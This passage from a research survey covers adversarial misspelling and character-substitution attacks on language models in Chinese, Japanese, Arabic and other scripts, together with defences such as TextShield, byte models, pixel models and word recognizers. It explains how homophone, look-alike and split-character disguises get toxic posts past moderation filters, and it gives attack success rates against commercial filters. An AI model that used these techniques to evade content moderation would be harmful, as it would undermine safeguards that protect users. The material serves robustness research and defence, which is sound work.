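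People also disguise words to get around political censorship. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) cites a 2015 study of activists in China who replaced censored keywords on the social network Weibo with words that sound the same. The substitutions worked against a filter that looked for exact keywords. A language model that helps moderators recognise disguised insults could also help censors recognise disguised protest, and activists who want to reach the general public can't easily switch to a private code.

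## How do these attacks work in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and other scripts?

Activists on Weibo could disguise a keyword without misspelling anything, because many Chinese characters share a sound. Chinese has few errors like "terrbile", which an English reader immediately recognizes as a non-word and corrects. Each Chinese character normally stands for one syllable and has its own meaning, and typing produces only whole characters. Most people type the sound in pinyin, the official spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and pick a character from a list. Others use keys that stand for strokes or components. With either method, a slip usually produces a valid but wrong character.

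The four character edits therefore have a different effect in Chinese. Swapping two neighbouring letters in English mostly produces nonsense, but swapping the two characters of 蜜蜂 ("bee") produces 蜂蜜 ("honey"). If a model takes in one token per character, this kind of edit gives it familiar tokens with the wrong meaning, rather than UNK or broken pieces.

An attacker also has far more characters to choose from in Chinese. Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, put the number at more than 50,000, which makes it hard to cover every disguise in training. Spelling correction is harder because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a corrector has to work out where words begin and end in text that the attacker has already altered. *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (2021) gives examples of disguised posts that got past the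 commercial filters of the Chinese companies Baidu and Netease.

### Sound, shape and components

Chinese writers have three main ways to replace a character. The first example below comes from research on offensive posts, but the phrase is harmless.

| Replacement | Original | Disguised | Literal meaning of the new characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sound | 河南人 (people from Henan) | 贺楠仁 | congratulate, nanmu tree, benevolence |
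| Similar shape | 赌博 (gambling) | 堵搏 | block, fight |
| Split into components | 炸弹 (bomb) | 火乍弓单 | fire, suddenly, bow, single |

When read aloud, the first disguise differs from the original only in the tone of its first syllable. The third looks like the original word stretched sideways, because 火 and 乍 are the left and right halves of 炸. Its edit distance from the original is 4, twice the word's length, but a reader can easily rejoin the halves.

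Chinese characters that look alike often sound alike, because many characters combine a component that hints at the meaning with one that hints at the sound. For example, 赌 ("gamble") and 堵 ("block") share their right-hand component, and both are pronounced *dǔ*. A defence that recognises sounds can therefore also catch some look-alikes.

Li and colleagues also list three simpler tricks: inserting a meaningless character, writing a word in pinyin, and using the traditional form of a simplified character. Over 98% of the disguised posts they examined used one of the six methods. Inserted characters and pinyin were the most common, probably because they take the least effort.

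### TextShield

TextShield has two stages. The first is a corrector, built with the encoder and decoder of a translation model, that treats disguised Chinese as a foreign language and translates it into ordinary Chinese. For each task, Li and colleagues trained it on two million pairs of sentences, each containing a normal sentence and a copy they had altered with the six tricks.

The second stage represents each remaining character in three ways. A meaning vector $V_S$ comes from the characters that usually appear around it. To get a shape vector $V_G$, the system draws the character as an image 24 pixels wide and high and runs a small image network on it. A sound vector $V_P$ comes from its pinyin. In one version of the system, each type of vector goes through its own network before the system joins the results end to end:

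$$V=F_s(V_S)\oplus F_g(V_G)\oplus F_p(V_P).$$

If someone writes 堵 for 赌, the meaning vector changes completely, the shape vector changes a little, and the sound vector stays the same. The classifier can learn to rely on the shape and sound vectors.

Li and colleagues trained classifiers for abusive and pornographic posts, using 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal posts for each. They then collected 2,000 disguised posts of each kind from social media. The table gives results for a small convolutional network. The figures for disguised posts cover only those with one altered word. The last column is for an attacker who queries the whole system, including its defences, and may alter up to four words.

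| Defence | Accuracy, ordinary posts (abuse) | Disguised abuse detected | Disguised pornography detected | Attack success (abuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48.8% | 49.6% | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector, a public spelling corrector | 84% | 49.1% | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| Baidu's spelling corrector | 85% | 49.8% | 56.8% | 78.6% |
| Three vectors only | 87% | 71.4% | 77.7% | 62.2% |
| Translation only | 87% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 37.5% |
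| Both stages | 88% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 21.9% |

Ordinary spelling correctors hardly helped and sometimes changed genuine toxic words into harmless ones. The translation stage contributed more than the three vectors. But it repaired fewer than 20% of the same-sound substitutions in the abusive posts, compared with over 60% of the inserted characters, so the second stage was still needed.

The best evidence for TextShield is its detection of real disguised posts, because people wrote them to get past filters. The attack's 21.9% success rate is less convincing evidence, because the attack could use only the six tricks on which the corrector had trained. It was a version of TextBugger, which Li had also helped to design. A writer who used a different trick might succeed more often. The comparison with four commercial filters, from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease, has the same problem. The attack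 succeeded against them 81 to 94% of the time, but their developers had not trained them on it.

### Pretraining on attacked text

TextShield puts its corrector in front of a classifier built for one task. *RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) instead builds resistance to attacks into a general Chinese language model, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Like TextShield, it uses the meaning, sound and shape of characters, but it differs in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Su and colleagues generated attacked versions of texts, with typos, synonyms and other changes, and used a contrastive objective, which rewards the model for treating two versions of the same text alike and different texts differently.

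WeChatAI, which developed the model, gives the test sentence "ba黎系_国的首都", which means "Paris is the capital of _", with a gap for the first character of a country's name. The first syllable of "Paris" is in pinyin, and the Cantonese word for "is" replaces the Mandarin one.

Su and colleagues report that RoCBert did better than strong rival models on five Chinese language tasks under three black-box attacks, with no loss on clean text. It also did best at detecting toxic posts that people had disguised by hand. This second result matters more for practical use because the automatic attacks may resemble the altered texts used in pretraining.

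### Large language models and disguised Chinese

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models could manage without a special defence. They took 4,582 sentences from Chinese social media, half of them offensive. Many of the harmless sentences contained the same swear words as the offensive ones, so a list of banned words could not reliably separate the two. A program then replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence with others that sound the same. In a second version, it replaced words with emojis.

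The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive sentences. Guessing would score about 0.5. Xiao and colleagues trained the first three models on another collection of offensive Chinese and used GPT-4o without further training.

| Model | Original | Same sound | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
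| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

Xiao and colleagues describe these losses as significant, but the same-sound characters lowered the three smaller models' scores by only 0.02 or 0.03. Those models also did poorly on the original sentences, so the disguised characters did not cause most of their errors. GPT-4o did better on the originals, so its score had more room to fall. Emojis lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.143 when the instructions were in English, but by only 0.042 when the instructions were in Chinese.

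The program used a general dictionary to choose which characters to replace, whether or not they made the sentence offensive. Someone trying to evade a filter would concentrate on the insults, so the test may understate the danger. The repeated rewriting in *EvoHarmBench* is closer to what such a person would do. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) offers another benchmark for toxic Chinese.

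Since same-sound characters have the same pinyin, Xiao and colleagues tried giving the models pinyin, either alone or alongside the characters. With pinyin alone, each of the three smaller models scored the same on original and disguised sentences, but those scores, between 0.61 and 0.64, were lower than the same models achieved by reading the disguised characters. Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar model, which ignored letter order, had a similar problem. Adding pinyin to the characters didn't help the smaller models either. Xiao and colleagues conclude that it made every model worse, but in their results GPT-4o's score on same-sound text rose from 0.727 to 0.741.

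GPT-4o also misinterpreted sentences that it classified correctly. It correctly called one disguised sentence offensive but interpreted some of the characters as a reference to domestic violence, while a Chinese annotator decoded them as part of a remark about "roasting" someone. A moderator who relied on the model's explanation would misunderstand the post.

### Japanese input errors

Japanese text mixes kanji (characters of Chinese origin) with two sets of syllable signs and some Latin letters. Most writers type the sound in Latin letters, and a program called an input method editor (IME) converts it into Japanese script. One wrong key can therefore change several characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) imitated this process in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* by converting words to Latin letters, making a typing error, and converting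 the result back.

The study tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, most of them adapted to Japanese, on 384 four-choice questions about academic subjects, common sense and Japanese culture. The errors affected about 10% of the eligible characters or words in the question and left the answers unchanged.

| Error | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9% |
| Two keys swapped | *sanka*, 参加 (participation), becomes *sanak*, 三亜k | 56.2% |
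| Wrong key | *noseru*, 乗せる (to place on), becomes *nosetu*, の節 | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 参加 (participation) becomes 酸化 (oxidation) | 60.5% |
| English typed in Japanese mode | minecraft becomes みねcらft | 60.9% |
| Full-width characters | AI becomes ＡＩ | 61.0% |

Only the first two kinds of error clearly hurt performance. They lowered average accuracy on the common-sense questions from 84.7% to 73.8% and 73.0%, respectively. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Wrong-key errors lowered accuracy by 9.3 points for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS but by only 2.1 points for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. However, the smallest model started at 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

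Replacing words with others that sound the same did surprisingly little damage. In one question, "currently" became "original sin", and the models could still work out which game console the question was about. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the sentence usually supplied enough information. The small effect may also be partly because some questions contained little or nothing the program could change. It could replace a word only if the word was on a prepared list of same-sound words, and it could garble English words only in questions that contained some.

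The smallest differences in the table are not meaningful. One model scored 3.7 points higher with full-width characters, which suggests roughly how much the results vary by chance. Full-width characters caused no loss here, whereas in Khan and P's test, full-width letters made the Laya model lose 71% of its correct answers. However, Khan and P altered the text much more heavily, and models trained on Japanese have seen many full-width letters because they are common in Japanese text.

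The most damaging errors in this test may also be the least likely to reach a model. A typist who sees "三亜k" will probably delete it, but could easily overlook 酸化, which is a real word. The test measures how well models handle these errors, but not how often people send them. For Chinese, Mibayashi and Ohshima point to READIN, a benchmark that covers errors in pinyin typing and speech recognition.

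### Arabic dots, vowel marks and joined letters

Arabic has an alphabet, so the usual character edits apply, but an attacker can also change a letter's dots. Several letters have the same basic shape and differ only in their dots. The word حبر, whose first letter has no dot, means "ink". One dot above that letter makes خبر ("news"), and one dot inside it makes جبر ("algebra").

Arabic writers normally leave out short vowels, which they can add as small marks above or below the letters. The letters كتب can mean "he wrote" or "books", and readers tell which from context. Each mark is stored as a separate character, so an attacker can insert marks without changing the letters.

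Third, most Arabic letters join their neighbours and change shape with their position in the word. The letter ع becomes عـ at the beginning, ـعـ in the middle and ـع at the end. The stored code stays the same, and the software chooses the shape. Adding or deleting a letter can therefore change the shapes of the letters beside it. A zero-width non-joiner, which is invisible inside an English word, can also leave a visible break in an Arabic word.

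*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* tested the first two features but not the third. Its five models, all descended from BERT or similar to it, had to decide whether tweets were positive or negative. One attack added vowel marks, as in the sentence "A friend is someone who comforts you in hard times":

- Original: الصديق هو من يواسيك وقت الضيق
- With marks: الصديق هُو مَنْ يُواسيكَ وَقَتُ الضيقِ

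Another attack replaced letters with look-alikes, mostly by changing their dots. A third imitated dialect spellings, such as هوا for هو ("he"). The last two columns show accuracy after adversarial training.

| Model | Unaltered | Vowel marks | Look-alikes | Dialect spellings | Vowel marks, trained | Look-alikes, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% | 22.6% | 20.9% |
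| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% | 55.7% | 57.4% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% | 95.7% | 89.6% |

With only two possible answers, AraBERT would have scored about 50% by guessing if the marks had just made the words unrecognisable. Because it scored 2%, the attack must have found marks that reversed its answers, which fits the paper's remark that it produced separate examples for each model. The attack also changed between 10% of the text for mBERT and 33% for XLM-T, so the columns don't compare the models under the same amount of change.

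Deleting all vowel marks would undo the vowel-mark attack and restore every tweet exactly, because the original tweets contained none, but the evaluation doesn't include this defense. It would be less suitable for the Quran or children's books, where the marks are standard. Look-alike letters are harder to undo because the dots are part of the letter. They can also mislead people, since adding a dot to the word for "ink" turns it into the word for "news". The evaluation checked whether meaning survived by comparing text vectors, which doesn't measure how many readers would misread the words.

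MARBERT resisted all three attacks even before adversarial training. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* suggests that it was more robust because its original training text included many tweets in dialect, some of them mixed with other scripts. Adversarial training improved AraBERT's score by about 20 points on the two worst attacks, but it was still wrong almost four times out of five.

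### Typing errors in twelve languages

These studies use different tasks and models, so their losses can't show which language is most at risk. Zhao and colleagues made a more direct comparison with MulTypo, their program for imitating keyboard errors. It covers twelve languages in ten scripts: Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil. It leaves out Chinese because people type it in pinyin, which is then converted to characters, so a typing error doesn't reach the text directly.

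MulTypo takes the layout of each language's keyboard from a public database. It chooses word $w$, with $|w|$ letters, with probability

$$P(w)=\frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{w'}\sqrt{|w'|}},$$

so a nine-letter word is three times as likely to get an error as a one-letter word. After each error, the program halves that word's weight to spread the errors out. To decide which swaps are plausible, it divides every keyboard between the left and right hands as an English touch typist would.

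MulTypo's errors seem more natural in some languages than in others. Zhao and colleagues asked at least fifteen people per language to judge fifteen sentences with MulTypo errors and fifteen with random edits. Armenian readers found an average of 10.2 of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.9 of the randomly edited ones. In Arabic the figures were 6.0 and 6.6, so MulTypo's errors were no more convincing than random ones.

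The table shows how much of their average score the models lost when the text had ten typos per hundred words. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
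| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope best in languages with plenty of training text and a Latin script, and that English is consistently among the most robust. The table only loosely supports this. Qwen lost more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. Gemma lost nothing in Greek, which has its own alphabet, but a great deal in Russian, which has abundant training text. Hindi is the only language in which all three model families lost more than 8%.

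Some of these oddities arise because each language's average covers only the tests that exist in that language. Greek, for example, has no version of the school maths test, one of the tasks that typos harmed most. With seventy typos per hundred words, the Qwen models' accuracy in maths fell from about 40% to about 27%, even though MulTypo never alters numbers. Such problems require a model to get every step right. On much harder competition problems, Qwen again tended to lose more accuracy in Russian and Bengali than in English, French or German. In translation, typos did less harm when the Gemma models translated from English than when they translated into it.

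### What carries over from one script to another

Familiarity with the noise seems to matter in every script. MARBERT was trained on messy tweets, and the Japanese models had seen full-width letters before being tested on them. Training otherwise identical models on clean and messy text in several scripts would show how much of the advantage comes from familiarity, but nobody has done this.

Specific attacks and defences transfer less well between scripts. Deleting vowel marks isn't possible in Chinese, for example, and a defence that compares pinyin is no use in Arabic. Allowing the same number of edits in each script doesn't make the comparison fair either, because one substitution in a Chinese sentence may replace a whole word, while one inserted vowel mark in Arabic may leave every letter unchanged.

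The evidence is thinnest for deliberate attacks outside Chinese and Arabic. The Japanese and multilingual studies used random errors, which show how models handle careless typing but not how much damage an attacker could do by choosing the errors. In Hindi and Bengali, ordinary typos already lower some models' scores by a tenth or more, and chosen errors would probably lower them considerably further. Even in Chinese, most of the tests use offensive posts, so they show little about translation or question answering.

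## Are models safer when they read characters, bytes or images of text?

Models that read single letters usually cope better with random typos than models that read whole words or subword tokens, as one would expect, since a typo leaves most of a word's letters unchanged. But in the most direct comparison, they coped worse when an attacker chose the typo.

### One chosen edit

Pruthi and colleagues mainly studied a word recognizer that repairs text, but they also compared four input formats without any repair. They trained four classifiers to label film reviews as positive or negative. Three were small recurrent networks that took words, characters or both as input, and the fourth was BERT, which uses subword tokens. The attacker followed the inner-letters rule and tried every permitted edit until one changed the label. The table shows accuracy in percent.

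| Input format | No attack | One swap | One added letter | One edit of any kind | Two edits of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 63.9 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 53.6 | 33.8 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 90.3 | 64.1 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

BERT was 11 points more accurate than the word model on clean reviews, but 13 points less accurate after one edit chosen by the attacker. The character model fell to 32.6% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

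The attacker tried every possible single edit, so the one-edit figures are the models' robust accuracy under these rules. The two-edit figures are only upper bounds on it, because the attacker fixed the most damaging first edit before looking for a second and so did not try every pair. Jones and colleagues count about 5 million permitted texts per review when up to two words may change.

Pruthi and colleagues attribute the result to how many different inputs each format gives the attacker. There are about 200 ways to misspell "beautiful" by adding a letter inside it. A word model replaces all of these strings with UNK, so the attacker gets only one new input to try. Character models and BERT process each string differently.

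This is also why a test with random typos can make a character model look safer than it is. Suppose that a random misspelling of "beautiful" fools a word model 20% of the time and a character model only 1% of the time. If the character model's 200 inputs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them fools it is still $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%. The real chance would be lower, because similar misspellings probably tend to succeed or fail together.

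The results for swaps fit this explanation. "Beautiful" allows only six swaps of neighbouring inner letters. BERT did as well as the word model when the attacker could only swap letters, but scored 14 points lower when the attacker added letters.

However, the four models differ in more than their input format. BERT is much larger and had already been trained on other text, and the character network was the least accurate before any edits, so its answers may have been easier to overturn. The fairest comparison is between the word network and the one that read both words and characters, since they were about equally accurate on clean reviews. Adding characters lowered accuracy by only 2 points under one edit and about 5 under two.

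### Misspellings that resemble other words

A character model can also confuse a misspelling with a different word, as the *HotFlip* classifier did when it mistook "loral" for "moral". The table lists the four known words that Ebrahimi and colleagues found closest to each of five misspellings, including "loral".

| Original | Misspelling | Closest known words |
|---|---|---|
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
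| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| you | yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

The misspelling "Actr" keeps much of the meaning of "actor", but a misspelled "Alps" turns into something like a part of the body. HotFlip's 98% success rate doesn't show that character models are weaker than word models, because Ebrahimi and colleagues did not run the same misspelling attack on a word model.

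Other studies found that reading characters made models more robust. In *Adv-BERT*, typos chosen to fool BERT also lowered the scores of two recurrent networks, but less for the one with information about characters. Gröndahl and colleagues found character models more robust than word models to swapped letters and to numbers in place of letters. Neither attack searched for the edits that worked best against the character model itself. DeepWordBug also hurt its word model more than its character model, but it chose only where to edit, not which of many misspellings to use.

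### Byte models

Xue and colleagues built ByT5 by changing mT5, Google's multilingual subword model, as little as possible. ByT5 looks up one of 256 vectors for each byte and passes the sequence through ordinary transformer layers. In the 582-million-parameter version of mT5, the tables of vectors for its vocabulary take up two-thirds of the parameters. ByT5 uses those parameters for wider layers instead.

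Later designs group the bytes to save computation. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, first train a small model to predict the next byte. Its uncertainty at position $i$ is the entropy

$$H(x_i)=-\sum_{v}p(x_i=v\mid x_{<i})\log p(x_i=v\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $v$ runs over the possible bytes. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, a new group, or patch, begins. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once the "M" is there, the rest of "Mozart" is easy and can share a patch. A light encoder computes a vector for each patch from its bytes, a large transformer processes the patches, and a light decoder turns the result back into bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) therefore has no fixed list of patches, and a misspelled patch still gets a vector that depends on its letters.

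*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) presents H-Net, which learns where to cut text as it trains the rest of the model. Its best version groups bytes in two stages. The first mostly cuts at spaces and around the first letters of words, and the second joins words into phrases such as "the backbone". H-Net often still cuts between words in text with the spaces removed.

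The three studies used nearly the same five kinds of noise, and none of the models in the table had trained on it. In the ByT5 test, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The BLT and H-Net tests use HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations. The table pairs each byte model with a subword model that had a similar budget. The figures below the first row are the points of accuracy lost.

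| | mT5 | ByT5 | Llama 3 | BLT | Subword transformer | H-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.1 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 10% of characters dropped | −18.3 | −11.4 | −25.3 | −22.4 | −27.3 | −27.5 |
| 20% of characters repeated | −12.3 | −5.9 | −22.1 | −14.0 | −29.5 | −29.2 |
| S P A C E D capitals | −34.4 | −24.4 | −33.5 | −22.7 | −26.4 | −31.1 |
| RanDOm capitals | −19.2 | −5.9 | −23.8 | −14.9 | −30.0 | −18.1 |
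| ALL CAPITALS | −8.1 | −1.7 | −6.2 | −3.3 | −15.0 | −0.5 |

ByT5 and BLT lost less than their subword counterparts under every kind of noise, but some of their largest advantages were on changes in capitalization, which aren't misspellings. With dropped letters, the noise closest to a real typo, BLT's advantage shrinks to about 3 points and H-Net's disappears. This slightly understates H-Net's robustness, because both models fell close to the 25% expected from guessing and the subword model had less accuracy to lose. H-Net kept 26% of its accuracy above guessing, compared with 17% for the subword model.

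More training text can have a similar effect. Pagnoni and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on about sixteen times as much text as BLT. Both models averaged 64.3% across the five kinds of noise.

Tests of newer byte models add little so far. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a successor to H-Net scored 39.7% on HellaSwag in capitals, compared with 29.6% for a subword Llama 3.2. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports an average of 29.00% over clean and noisy text for its byte model and 27.73% for a subword transformer. Neither average is far above guessing, so the difference between them hardly matters.

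The best-controlled evidence comes from Altıntaş and colleagues, who trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers. The byte model was fairly robust to altered text in several languages. But the model with the smallest average performance loss, 17%, used a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens, all learned from English, so reading small units is evidently not the only way to make a model robust.

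### The price of bytes

ByT5 took about a third longer to train than mT5. Once trained, it was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower at classifying sentence pairs, but about as fast at converting single words to pronunciations. On clean English classification, it was more accurate than mT5 in the two smallest sizes and slightly less accurate in the larger ones.

Grouping bytes into patches removes much of this extra computation. BLT's patches averaged about 4.5 bytes in the main accuracy test, close to the length of a Llama 3 token, and 8-byte patches would cut the computation needed to run the model by nearly half. BLT averaged 61.1% on seven clean tasks, compared with 60.0% for Llama 3 after training with the same amount of computation.

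Some claims that byte models match subword models rest on bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this measure favours some tokenizers even when the models have learned nothing. The measure also correlated only weakly with scores on four benchmarks among models trained with 85 tokenizers. Task accuracy is therefore better evidence of what a byte model loses by not using subwords.

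Byte models can do much worse than subword models on unaltered programming problems. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte model solved 26.2% of them and a subword model solved 32.9%. After changes to names, formatting and wording that kept the problems' meaning, the byte model solved 18.7% and the subword model 14.9%. Most of the byte model's advantage here came from changes in spacing and indentation. A third model, trained mostly on compressed text, solved 32.9% of the unaltered problems and 19.1% of the altered ones, so the byte model's lower score on unaltered problems may be avoidable.

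### Text as an image

Eger and colleagues defended against VIPER by adding pixel vectors to a model that still took in characters. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, gave a translation system only an image of the source sentence. Their program draws the sentence in greyscale and cuts the image into overlapping vertical slices. A small image network turns each slice into a vector, and an otherwise ordinary transformer translates the sequence of vectors into subword tokens.

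The visual system's score hardly changed even when Latin look-alikes replaced every Russian letter that has one, while a character model scored 0.2 BLEU with only half of the words affected. Adding Arabic vowel marks lowered the visual system's score by at most 4 BLEU and the subword system's by up to 31. On German text with rearranged letters, the subword system scored 1.9 BLEU and the visual system 25.9. The visual system's advantage was smaller when numbers replaced letters, because many of those substitutions depend more on convention than on appearance.

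With real noise, the visual system lost most of its advantage. On French Reddit posts, it scored 26.3 and the subword system 26.4. On German posts, it scored 20.4, ahead of the subword system's 18.2 but slightly behind a character system's 20.7. The systems had trained on TED talks, so part of the difficulty was unfamiliar subject matter.

An average German sentence came to 32 subword tokens, 104 characters or, at a typical setting, 66 image slices. Training on those slices took about twice as long as on subwords. On clean text in seven languages, the visual system scored between 1.3 BLEU below the subword system and 1.5 above it.

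In *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), Rust, Lotz and colleagues applied the idea to a general language model called PIXEL. It draws text as a strip 16 pixels high and divides the strip into square patches. During pretraining, the model learns to reconstruct the pixels of a quarter of the patches, which are hidden from it. PIXEL learned from nearly the same English text as BERT.

When look-alike characters replaced letters, PIXEL labelled more than 92% of parts of speech correctly, while BERT's accuracy fell to 38%. Both models had been fine-tuned on the same kind of noise, so the result doesn't show how well they handle attacks they haven't seen. Rust and colleagues also found that PIXEL can struggle with an unfamiliar font without further training. On a set of clean English tasks, PIXEL averaged 74.1, compared with 80.0 for BERT.

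PIXEL can't write text, but several successors can. *PIXAR* (2024) introduced a model that produces its output as image patches. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) describes one that takes in images but writes ordinary text, so its output doesn't need OCR. *MIXAR* (2026) extends the approach to several languages and 477 million parameters. As look-alikes replaced more letters, its accuracy fell more slowly than that of models with tokenizers, but the model is still tiny by current standards.

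### Attackers who search

ByT5, BLT, H-Net, PIXEL and Salesky's system were tested on text altered at random or by a fixed rule. Unlike Pruthi and colleagues' comparison, none of these tests included a search for the most damaging edits.

Their explanation suggests that byte models would have the same weakness as character models, since every misspelling produces a different sequence of bytes. A strong byte model may still withstand an attacker's search for misspellings that fool it better than a small recurrent network would, if each one is much less likely to work. BLT and H-Net might also give attackers another weakness to exploit, because an edit can change where the model splits the text as well as the letters inside each piece.

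Hundreds of look-alike character codes produce almost the same picture, so an attacker gains little by trying them all against a pixel model. UNK gives a word model the same advantage but loses the word, which a pixel model keeps. Ordinary misspellings still produce different pictures. *MIXAR* warns that image models are known to be sensitive to adversarial changes and that pixel-based language models may inherit the problem. An attacker who submits text can't adjust single pixels, because the model's own software draws the letters, but could still search through thousands of accented and unusual characters for ones that mislead the model.

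## Can a spelling corrector or word recognizer repair the text first?

A developer can put a second program in front of a model to correct misspellings without changing the model's input format. It can be a spell checker, which replaces words it flags as errors, or a word recognizer, which predicts the intended word at every position. With a recognizer $W$ and a classifier $C$, the system computes $C(W(s))$ for a sentence $s$. Pruthi and colleagues point out that one recognizer can serve several classifiers and can be trained on any correctly spelled text, because a program can misspell the text and keep the original as the right answer.

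### Why ordinary spell checkers fall short

A simple spell checker looks up each word in a dictionary. If the word isn't there, the checker suggests dictionary words a few edits away and ranks them, for example by how common they are. *LipSpell* (2026) describes a checker that combines edit distance, sound, keyboard layout and word frequency. This checker is fast and needs no neural network, but it treats each word separately, so it can't tell when someone has written "there" for "their".

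Correcting the text first works well for accidental errors, most of which are one edit away from the right word. Heavier scrambling leaves words too many edits away for a corrector to find the right one. Sakaguchi and colleagues gave the "Cambridge University" passage to Enchant, a widely used checker, which turned "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" into "Ecuadoran to a searcher at Brigade Nerviness". One commercial checker produced "Occurring to a scholarch at Cambridge Inertias", and another left several of the long words unchanged.

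Unlike a careless typist, an attacker can keep trying edits until the spell checker picks a wrong word. Even against random errors, Google's spell checker recovered less than a third of the lost translation quality in Belinkov and Bisk's French and German tests.

### The semi-character network

Sakaguchi and colleagues built a word recognizer that ignores the order of a word's inner letters. Its input for each word has three parts:

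$$x=\begin{bmatrix} b\\ i\\ e\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $b$ marks the first letter, $e$ marks the last letter, and $i$ counts the letters in between. With an alphabet of 76 characters, each part has 76 entries and the whole vector has 228. For "University", the entries that aren't zero are:

| Part | Entries |
|---|---|
| First letter | U = 1 |
| Inner letters | e = 1, i = 2, n = 1, r = 1, s = 1, t = 1, v = 1 |
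| Last letter | y = 1 |

"Uinervtisy" has the same first letter, last letter and counts as "University", so it produces the same vector. The eight inner letters, two of which are "i", have $8!/2=20{,}160$ possible orders, all of which give the network the same input. Deleting or adding an inner letter changes one of the counts by 1 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

The vectors go into a recurrent network, which processes the sentence word by word and chooses each output from a list of 10,000 words. Unlike Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar model, which averaged all of a word's letters, this network keeps the outer letters separate. "Salt" and "slat" still share a vector, so the network must use the surrounding words to distinguish them.

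Sakaguchi and colleagues trained the network on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and misspelled every word longer than three letters. The table shows the percentage of words that each system restored in 2,416 new sentences. CharCNN is a network that reads the letters in order.

| System | Jumbled | One letter deleted | One letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
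| CharCNN | 17.17 | 21.30 | 35.00 |
| Enchant | 57.15 | 37.01 | 88.54 |
| Semi-character network | 98.96 | 85.74 | 96.70 |

The jumbled words favour the semi-character network, since jumbling doesn't change its input. Its lead on the other two kinds of error is better evidence that it works. Deletions were the hardest because they remove information. "Mss", for example, could stand for "mess", "mass" or "miss". Most of the network's mistakes on jumbled words, apart from lost capitals, were anagrams such as "form" and "from" or "trail" and "trial".

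The network also resembles human readers in which scrambles cause it the most difficulty. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a separate version for each kind of scramble, using input that did not record the order of the scrambled letters. Accuracy was 98.96% when only the inner letters could move, 98.68% when the inner and last letters could move, and 98.12% when the inner and first letters could move. Rayner and colleagues found the same order of difficulty in their reading experiment. However, the three accuracies lie within one percentage point, much closer together than the readers' speeds, and the gap between the first two was not clearly significant. The match may simply reflect how many English words become anagrams of each other under each rule, in which case it wouldn't show that the network reads as people do.

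### What to do with unknown words

Pruthi and colleagues pointed out that Sakaguchi and colleagues tested only words on the network's own list. A recognizer with only a few words on its list could therefore have scored 100%, even though an attacker would target the words missing from it.

In their own system, the semi-character network can also answer UNK when it doesn't recognise a word. They tried three ways of handling that answer:

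- **Pass-through** sends the word to the classifier exactly as the user typed it.
- **Neutral word** replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
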